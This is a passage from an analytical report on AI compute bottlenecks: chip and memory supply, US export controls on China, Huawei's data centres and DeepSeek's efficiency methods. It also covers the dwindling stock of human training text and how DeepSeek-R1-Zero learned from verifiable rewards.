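If memory becomes easier to get, logic could become the limit instead. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's Rubin and other new AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process. In 2025 the four designers used about 10% of all 3- and 5-nanometre wafers. Only 37% of the total were 3-nanometre wafers, so if all the designers' AI chips had used that process, they would have needed 27% of its output, even without any growth in demand.

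AI chip designers can still outbid other buyers for logic wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers together, and phone makers that sell fewer phones because of the memory shortage will also need fewer logic dies. That should delay a shortage of logic, but not by much if AI demand continues to more than double each year. TSMC would then have to build more factories, and it would need EUV machines from the same supplier as the memory manufacturers.

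## China: ample electricity and few advanced chips

xAI had chips in Memphis before it had grid power. Chinese AI companies have the opposite problem. China adds power stations faster than any other country, but the United States restricts its access to leading chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines for making both. China is therefore a natural experiment in how far electricity and clever design can replace chips. It isn't a clean experiment, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend and Beijing blocks some of the chips that Washington allows.

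### The export controls

The US Commerce Department has changed its rules nearly every year since 2022. Most of the dates below come from Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. The date of the memory rule comes from Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), and the date of the latest rule comes from National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

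| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | It adds chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and covers Chinese companies' overseas branches |
| December 2024 | It adds HBM and more kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration declines to enforce in May |
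| January 2026 | Washington starts to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to five more countries |

The H200 rule has had less effect than its terms suggest, and part of China's chip shortage is Beijing's own choice. Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But Beijing restricts H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these chips equal about two thirds of the computing power that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce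 in 2026. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason.

The November rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, most of them in Southeast Asia. A data centre now needs a licence if it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing that companies use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed.

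### Electricity supply in the two countries

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its lead is growing. In 2025 it added over eight times as much generating capacity as the United States, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China's annual additions above those of the rest of the world combined. Both are opinion pieces, but the broad picture isn't in dispute. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated power, but so is most new American capacity, and China is still adding far more.

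China's AI chips need little of this power. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, described below, work out at about 1,500 W per chip. Huawei made around 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and should make 1.5 million in 2026, so running all of them would take about 3.5 GW. Heffernan estimates that they can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres will be 49 GW short of power by 2028.

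### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei has a data centre site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the regions to which a state programme steers data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (*Geopolitics of AI*).

The researchers used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, which shows how much heat the units can remove and so how much electricity the computers can use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that four buildings have the dense cooling that AI chips need, with a combined capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the district, to get about 217 MW for the four buildings, or 170 MW for the three in operation by August 2026. These estimates can be checked against the capacity of the site's substation (304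 MW) and backup generators (230 MW).

The images also show when a building starts operating. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. Cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers are further signs.

To estimate computing capacity from power, the researchers worked out which chips Huawei had sold early enough to be in the buildings. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with roughly three quarters of an H100's speed, and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100s. The estimate depends heavily on the 76% occupancy figure, which covers the whole district. Even if every rack at Horinger were full, the site would have only about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity instead of 7%.

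Horinger's 170 MW is about 18% of the IT power that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in June. So the fourteenfold gap in computing is a roughly 5.6-fold gap in power multiplied by a 2.6-fold gap in computing per watt. Xataka cites a separate estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's.

The construction timeline suggests that chips held the site back. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), one building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but didn't start operating until May 2026. A chip shortage would explain the 15-month wait, although the missing towers could also have caused some of it. xAI had far worse access to the grid, but its first cluster at Colossus 2 was running about eight months after work began.

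The data-centre company VNET has a larger AI site than the one at Horinger. It is at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). That is only about a tenth of Colossus 2.

### Where China gets its computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate counts chips by location, so China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

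Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, also counts rented chips. It puts China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Remote access supplies 24% of the 2026 total and smuggling 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Washington is now trying to close both routes, which together supply nearly half of the computing power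 available to Chinese companies. The 2027 forecast predates the November rule and assumed that rented chips would make up almost a third of the total.

### Using electricity to make up for weaker chips

Huawei compensates for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs closely enough to work on one model almost like a single machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 chips in one rack. The speed and power figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

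| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Speed per watt | 5.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 1.24 × 10^12 FLOP/s |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast but uses almost four times the power, so Nvidia's does 2.3 times as much per watt.

The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. Matching one Nvidia rack takes 60% of a CloudMatrix. That share uses 335 kW, 190 kW more than the Nvidia rack. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 190 kW costs about $170,000 a year. The Nvidia rack's 72 chips would cost about $2.9 million at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for the newer B300.

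Jensen Huang has used this reasoning to argue that China already has enough computing power. In a podcast quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he asked why Chinese companies can't combine four or ten times as many chips if energy is nearly free. But this method makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, and China is short of chips in number as well as quality. Matching the Nvidia rack's 72 chips takes 230 Ascends.

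Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. To match Nvidia, Huawei would need to make about 30 million Ascend 910Cs. At Horinger's efficiency, they would draw 48 GW, which China could probably supply within a few years, but it could not make the chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said that the company can't even satisfy demand within China (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

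The supply of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Much of the memory in its recent chips is foreign and was either stockpiled or smuggled. In one scheme, suppliers shipped Samsung memory to China inside cheap chip packages that complied with export rules, and workers there unsoldered it for use in Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

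Huawei has adapted to the shortage by making two versions of its new Ascend 950 chip. The 950PR appears to use slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for reading a user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM and is better at writing the answer, which requires the chip to keep fetching the model's parameters. Both versions are about half as fast as an H100.

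Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM. Chinese memory production should grow quickly after that, but slow chips would then become the main limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Heffernan cites an estimate that 26% of SMIC's advanced dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

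### DeepSeek-V3 and the use of better methods

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model scored 88.5% on MMLU, almost the same as Llama 3.1 405B's 88.6%. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used three techniques to keep the amount of computation low.

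The first is a mixture of experts with very small experts. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small networks, and a router picks eight of them for each token according to how well they suit it. One more expert handles every token. With 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active at a time, the training formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But all 671 billion of its parameters have to be in memory, because the router may send a token to any expert. Sparse experts therefore reduce the arithmetic required but not the memory, which is the component China finds hardest to get.

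The second technique reduces the other main use of memory. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it can compare new tokens with them. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores one list of 576 numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, this takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token document therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so a chip can serve more users at once.

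Third, DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to compute with than 16-bit ones and take up half the memory. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors can build up. DeepSeek gave every small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large number reduced precision only within its block. It also added up the products at higher precision. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

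DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.79 million chip-hours for training, against Meta's 30.84 million. DeepSeek's chips each did about 340 trillion useful FLOP/s, slightly less than Meta's, even with the faster 8-bit arithmetic. So the sparse experts account for nearly all of the elevenfold saving. The 8-bit arithmetic probably made up for the H800's slower connections and the extra communication between experts.

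DeepSeek priced the run at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. On the same basis, Llama 3.1 405B cost $62 million. The $5.6 million covers only the final training of one model, not earlier research, failed experiments, salaries or data preparation. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's release price would cost about $70 million. The $5.6 million figure is a fair measure of the run's efficiency, but not of the resources needed to build a company that can do such a run.

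### How fast methods improve, and how far Chinese models trail

One pair of models can't show how quickly algorithms improve in general, particularly since Meta chose not to use sparse experts. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared many models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

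These gains don't help every developer equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the improvement over that period to the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Small models gained much less. Better algorithms can therefore only partly replace chips, because some of them help most when a developer has many chips.

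Estimates of China's lag differ mostly because they compare different models and periods:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese and US models since 2023, Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Chinese and US models in 2026, Institute for Progress | 6.5 months |
| Chinese and US models in early 2026, Graylin | 2 to 3 months |

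Most of the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. The four-month lag is slightly longer than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Graylin's figure is the outlier, and he does not explain how he reached it. The other estimates fit a lag of four to seven months.

A small average lag can also hide larger lags in particular areas. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon published its weights. A joint US and British assessment found the model significantly weaker than the latest US models at cyber tasks (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

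DeepSeek's more recent model, V4, is designed to run on Huawei's chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* cites a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has booked half of Huawei's production of its Ascend 950 chip. DeepSeek is also planning a data centre of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, that would use Huawei chips. The data centre could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*).

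Training a model on Chinese chips is harder than running a finished one on them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but many Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. A recent study found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

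### Why the models are closer than the chips

The Institute for Progress estimates that US developers have about 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese developers. It estimates that this should give the US a lead of about 13 months, twice the lead it observes. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The 13 months look reasonable. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, then compute and algorithms together must advance about 13-fold a year. Compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, which leaves 2.6-fold for algorithms, close to the 2.8 above. The institute may have used the same research, so this shows only that its numbers are consistent. On the same scale, a lead of 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold advantage. Chinese developers therefore perform as though they had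 a quarter of the compute, when they have a sixteenth, and this difference needs an explanation.

Distillation probably explains part of this, but the institute's evidence for how much is indirect, since it is only what the compute estimate leaves unexplained. Uncounted chips could also account for some of the gap, but even smuggling at the top of Epoch AI's range would give China only about 50% more compute, well short of fourfold. Chinese developers may also have better methods. Graylin argues that distillation can't be the main explanation because researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers, and adds that US developers learn from one another's models too. China's embassy has said the accusation that Moonshot copied US models is entirely unfounded. Unlike the other explanations, distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a developer stay close behind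 but not take the lead.

Graylin also credits the controls with forcing Chinese companies to become efficient. DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow connections supports this, since a developer with ordinary H100s would have had less reason to do it. The evidence is weaker for the other techniques. Google had trained large mixtures of experts years earlier, and using less memory for attention saves money for anyone who sells tokens. The chip shortage may have brought these improvements forward, but they didn't give China a lasting advantage, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and US developers can apply them to many more chips.

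The evidence that the controls slowed China is strong and mainly concerns hardware. Huawei can't get enough memory or the best chipmaking machines, and more electricity or money won't quickly provide them. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But the controls explain only part of the gap in compute. Heffernan cites a projection that the biggest US technology companies will invest $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's. US spending would be 7.5 times China's, nearly the same as the ratio between the two countries' shares of AI compute. The controls cause some of this difference in spending, because Chinese companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. But even with free trade, they would probably have bought far fewer chips than their US rivals.

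The November rule should make the effect of the controls easier to judge. If the US government enforces it, Chinese companies could lose about a quarter of their computing power by the end of February 2027, with no matching change in their talent or methods. If their lag then grew well beyond seven months, that would be good evidence that chips had been limiting them. If the lag did not change, distillation and better methods would look more important, unless smuggled chips had replaced the rented ones.

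## The supply of human text for training

Manufacturers can make more chips and utilities can build more power stations, but people cannot quickly write as much text as the internet already holds. Since 2022, researchers at Epoch AI have been forecasting when language models will have been trained on all the existing human text. Enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with what developers did.

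### The forecast

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. They defined this as the kinds of text that developers then preferred: books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia, code and filtered web pages. The largest training sets already held up to 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year, so the high-quality text would probably run out before 2026.

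Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028 in a new version with the same title. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than books and papers, which made the estimated stock of usable text about five times larger. They had also found that training a model on the same text several times can be useful, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

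The new estimate starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find, which holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The 500 trillion words in another Epoch AI study from 2024 would be about 650 trillion tokens, well within that range. The estimate is then reduced to exclude poor text and increased to account for repeated use in training. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times gives 306 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

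The demand for text follows from training compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so the training formula becomes C = 6 × (D/20) × D. Solving for D gives:

D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to this projection and one based on the past growth of training sets. Their median date for using up the stock was 2028, with an 80% chance of it falling between 2026 and 2032.

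Developers who want models that are cheap to run would run out of text sooner. If they train on five times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute uses √5, or 2.2, times as much text, and they run out about a year earlier. Progress would not stop immediately, because a developer could keep enlarging the model on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models as much as using up to 100 times more compute would, before the gains level off.

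### What has happened since

The 2022 forecast underestimated the stock of high-quality text. Llama 3.1's training set held nearly 12 trillion words in 2024, more than the forecast's estimate of the entire stock, and developers did not run out.

The 2024 forecast is harder to judge. Llama 2 was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion in 2024, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its next model, Qwen3, in 2025, but Apertus, released the same year, used only 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that language training sets grow 3.7-fold a year over the long run. At that rate, a set the size of Llama 3.1's in July 2024 would have grown to 300 trillion tokens by about October 2026, and no known training set is close to that size. The leading developers disclose too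 little to show whether their training sets kept growing.

Training compute is a better way to check the forecast. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use about 41 trillion tokens, a seventh of the effective stock. A run that used the whole stock would need 100 times as much compute, and compute growing fivefold a year would reach that level around the middle of 2028. The forecast date is still plausible if compute keeps growing and developers keep using it to train on text.

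Elon Musk claimed that AI training had already exhausted practically all human knowledge, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. That could be nearly true of books, papers and other edited text, but it is not true of the web.

For most languages, though, text is already scarce. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, as Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. If Chinese has a similar share of the web's text, the indexed web holds about 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering, less than half the number used to train Llama 3.1. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Chinese developers can also train on English, and what a model learns in one language partly carries over to another, so the shortage matters most for local subjects.

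### Reading the same text more than once

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them on the same text up to 1,500 times. In the clearest comparison, they trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion different tokens once, and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

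They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first one, and R* is a constant that came out at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes over new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
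| 40 | 14.9 |
| unlimited | 16 |

The figures at the bottom of the table are too optimistic because the formula has no term for overfitting. A model that made 44 passes over its data got worse partway through training. Developers can also stretch the supply by adding computer code. Models did as well on language tasks when Python code made up half of their training data, so a developer could double the data with code, train on all of it four times and get roughly the benefit of eight times as much text.

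In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much further a developer with plenty of compute could go. They trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, larger models and extra passes soon led to overfitting. The remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes it harder for the model to memorise particular passages. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times stronger than usual.

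They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They projected that the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit of all these methods. Running eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one, but a single small model trained to imitate their average kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, training this way on 4 billion tokens gave better results than normal training on 73 billion.

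Diffusion language models looked like another solution. They learn to fill in hidden words in any order instead of always predicting the next one. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary model when both trained for the equivalent of about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code.

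Most of that advantage disappears in a fairer comparison. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to the random hiding of words, which makes memorising harder, and finds that ordinary models can catch up with similar measures. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Also hiding some of the ordinary model's input words had about the same effect as training it on 1.3 times as much text.

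The main doubt about all these gains is whether they hold in large models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that repeated text loses value faster in larger models. According to its fitted formula, repetition can at best triple the text available to a model with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it adds less than 60%. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise finds that the harm from overfitting rises faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models.

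Qin and colleagues' models had at most 600 million parameters, so the figure for 70 billion is a very long extrapolation. But if it is roughly right, Epoch AI's forecast overestimates how much frontier models benefit from repeated text. Without that benefit, the stock in the example above would be about 100 trillion tokens, and a training run only six times larger than Grok 4's would use it up.

### Filtering and rewriting

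Filtering raises the quality of web text but leaves much less of it. FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection, keeps pages that a model rates as educational. About 80% of the collection is near-duplicates, and only 0.2 trillion tokens are unique. Anyone who trains on several trillion tokens from such a collection is repeating text many times.

Developers have therefore started to rewrite web pages as well as select them. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used models to rewrite web pages in other formats, then trained new models on equal parts rewritten and original text. Models trained on the best existing collection of unrewritten text averaged 13.8 across 12 tests. Rewriting pages as maths problems raised the average to 15.3, as tables to 14.8, as lists of questions and answers to 14.5, and as tutorials to 14.3. Only one of eight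 older rewriting styles beat the unrewritten text, so the benefit depends heavily on the format.

The rewriting can take little compute. A model with 1 billion parameters produced text at least as useful as that from a model with 27 billion, and the team used a similarly small model to make a public collection of 486 billion tokens.

Rewritten text adds much less than the same amount of new text would. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), rewriting every document 32 times helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and further rewrites would probably have added little. Splitting up each document and inserting explanations of how one part leads to the next raised the figure to 1.80. These were small models trained on 200 million tokens. The model that did the rewriting had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of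 the gain may come from its knowledge, although Kim, Kotha and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it. Qin and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters.

### Images, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. Their two estimates of the number of images online, 1.3 trillion and 9.5 trillion, therefore correspond to 38 trillion and 284 trillion tokens. These would be a useful addition, but a training set that doubles every year would soon use them up. In a wider study, Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio together could triple the data available for training. With these included, it puts the supply in 2030 at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, a range too wide to constrain the forecast much.

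Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens. Using both would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but would seriously violate users' privacy. The text also belongs to rival companies and is probably of lower quality than web pages.

Paying people to write would be too slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

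### Training on a model's own output

Models write much faster than people. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Researchers disagree about whether other models can learn from this text.

Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Within a few generations the output degenerated into nonsense, as 아시아경제 recounts in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*. This is known as model collapse, and rare material is lost first. If a fact appears on average once in each sample of a model's text, about 37% of samples will omit it by chance. A model trained only on one of those samples never learns the fact, so later models trained on its output can't recover it.

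The experiment depends on discarding the human text, which no developer has a reason to do. If each generation also trains on the original text, its training data still includes the rare material. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and others, in which mixing human and generated text prevents or reduces the damage. All the rewriting experiments described above mixed in original text, and their models improved.

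The mixing result counters the most alarming version of the argument, but generated text can still contain errors that nobody has checked. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that the resource running out is independent evidence that a text is true. They work for Alibaba and recommend commercial platforms as a source of such evidence, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Still, their point explains why generated data has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

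### Blocked crawlers and copyright

A page on the indexed web may be unavailable for training. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away, although compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year these files had restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and 28% of the text from its most important sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. These restrictions reduce the quality of the supply more than the quantity, because the best-maintained sites are the most likely to block crawlers.

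Some publishers sell AI companies access to their text. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were already racing to secure good data sources. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI that year was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI instead of selling it access.

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit over how Anthropic obtained books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the fair use exception in US copyright law covered both training on books and scanning printed books the company had bought. He ruled that it did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to keep as a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past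 conduct and does not license future training.

If every author could charge $3,000 per book, 15 trillion tokens of text would cost more than $300 billion. A 100,000-word book has about 133,000 tokens, so the price would be over 2 cents per token. Alsup's ruling allows a much cheaper option, which is to buy second-hand books and scan them. Half a million books at $10 each would cost $5 million, plus scanning. The $1.5 billion settlement is only about 4% of the capital cost of Colossus 2.

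Other courts have been less favourable to developers. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors suing it had given too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. If judges come to share Chhabria's view, the law could shrink the stock of usable text much faster than growing models use it up.

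### Whether the limit has slowed progress

There is little sign that a shortage of text has slowed AI progress so far. If text were the limit, AI companies would have idle chips for lack of it, but they have been short of chips throughout. Training compute grew about fivefold a year until at least mid-2025, when Grok 4 was released. With a constant number of tokens per parameter, that growth requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. Alibaba's training sets grew by nearly that much, doubling between 2024 and 2025.

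The clearest change is that companies now pay for datasets designed by experts. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that Snorkel AI, which moved from selling labelling tools to selling these datasets, tripled its valuation to over $3.5 billion within a year. For a cancer centre, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and labelled 3,200 records by hand to test the rules. The resulting model was 93% accurate. Such data is expensive per token, but it covers professional work that people rarely describe on the open web.

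In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that models may get past the shortage of human text fairly smoothly by learning from their own actions in simulations and the real world. This is most convincing where a program or an experiment can show whether an action worked. Human text is much harder to replace in history, law or a language with few speakers, and a shortage there could slow progress even while models improve quickly at mathematics and code.

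## Mathematics: training data made by computation

When a computer can check the answers, developers can make useful training data without human-written solutions. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve hard maths problems from its own attempts. DeepSeek supplied the questions and a way to check the answers, but no worked solutions.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When an automatic check determines the reward, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It usually starts from a base model, which has only been through pre-training, the earlier stage in which it learned to predict text.

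### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A program then scores them. For a maths question, it compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, it runs the code on test cases. The model also gets a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

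The training program then compares each answer with the others to the same question. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a right answer gets more weight when right answers are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

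Finally, the program changes the parameters to make tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in the other answers less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for differing too much from a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

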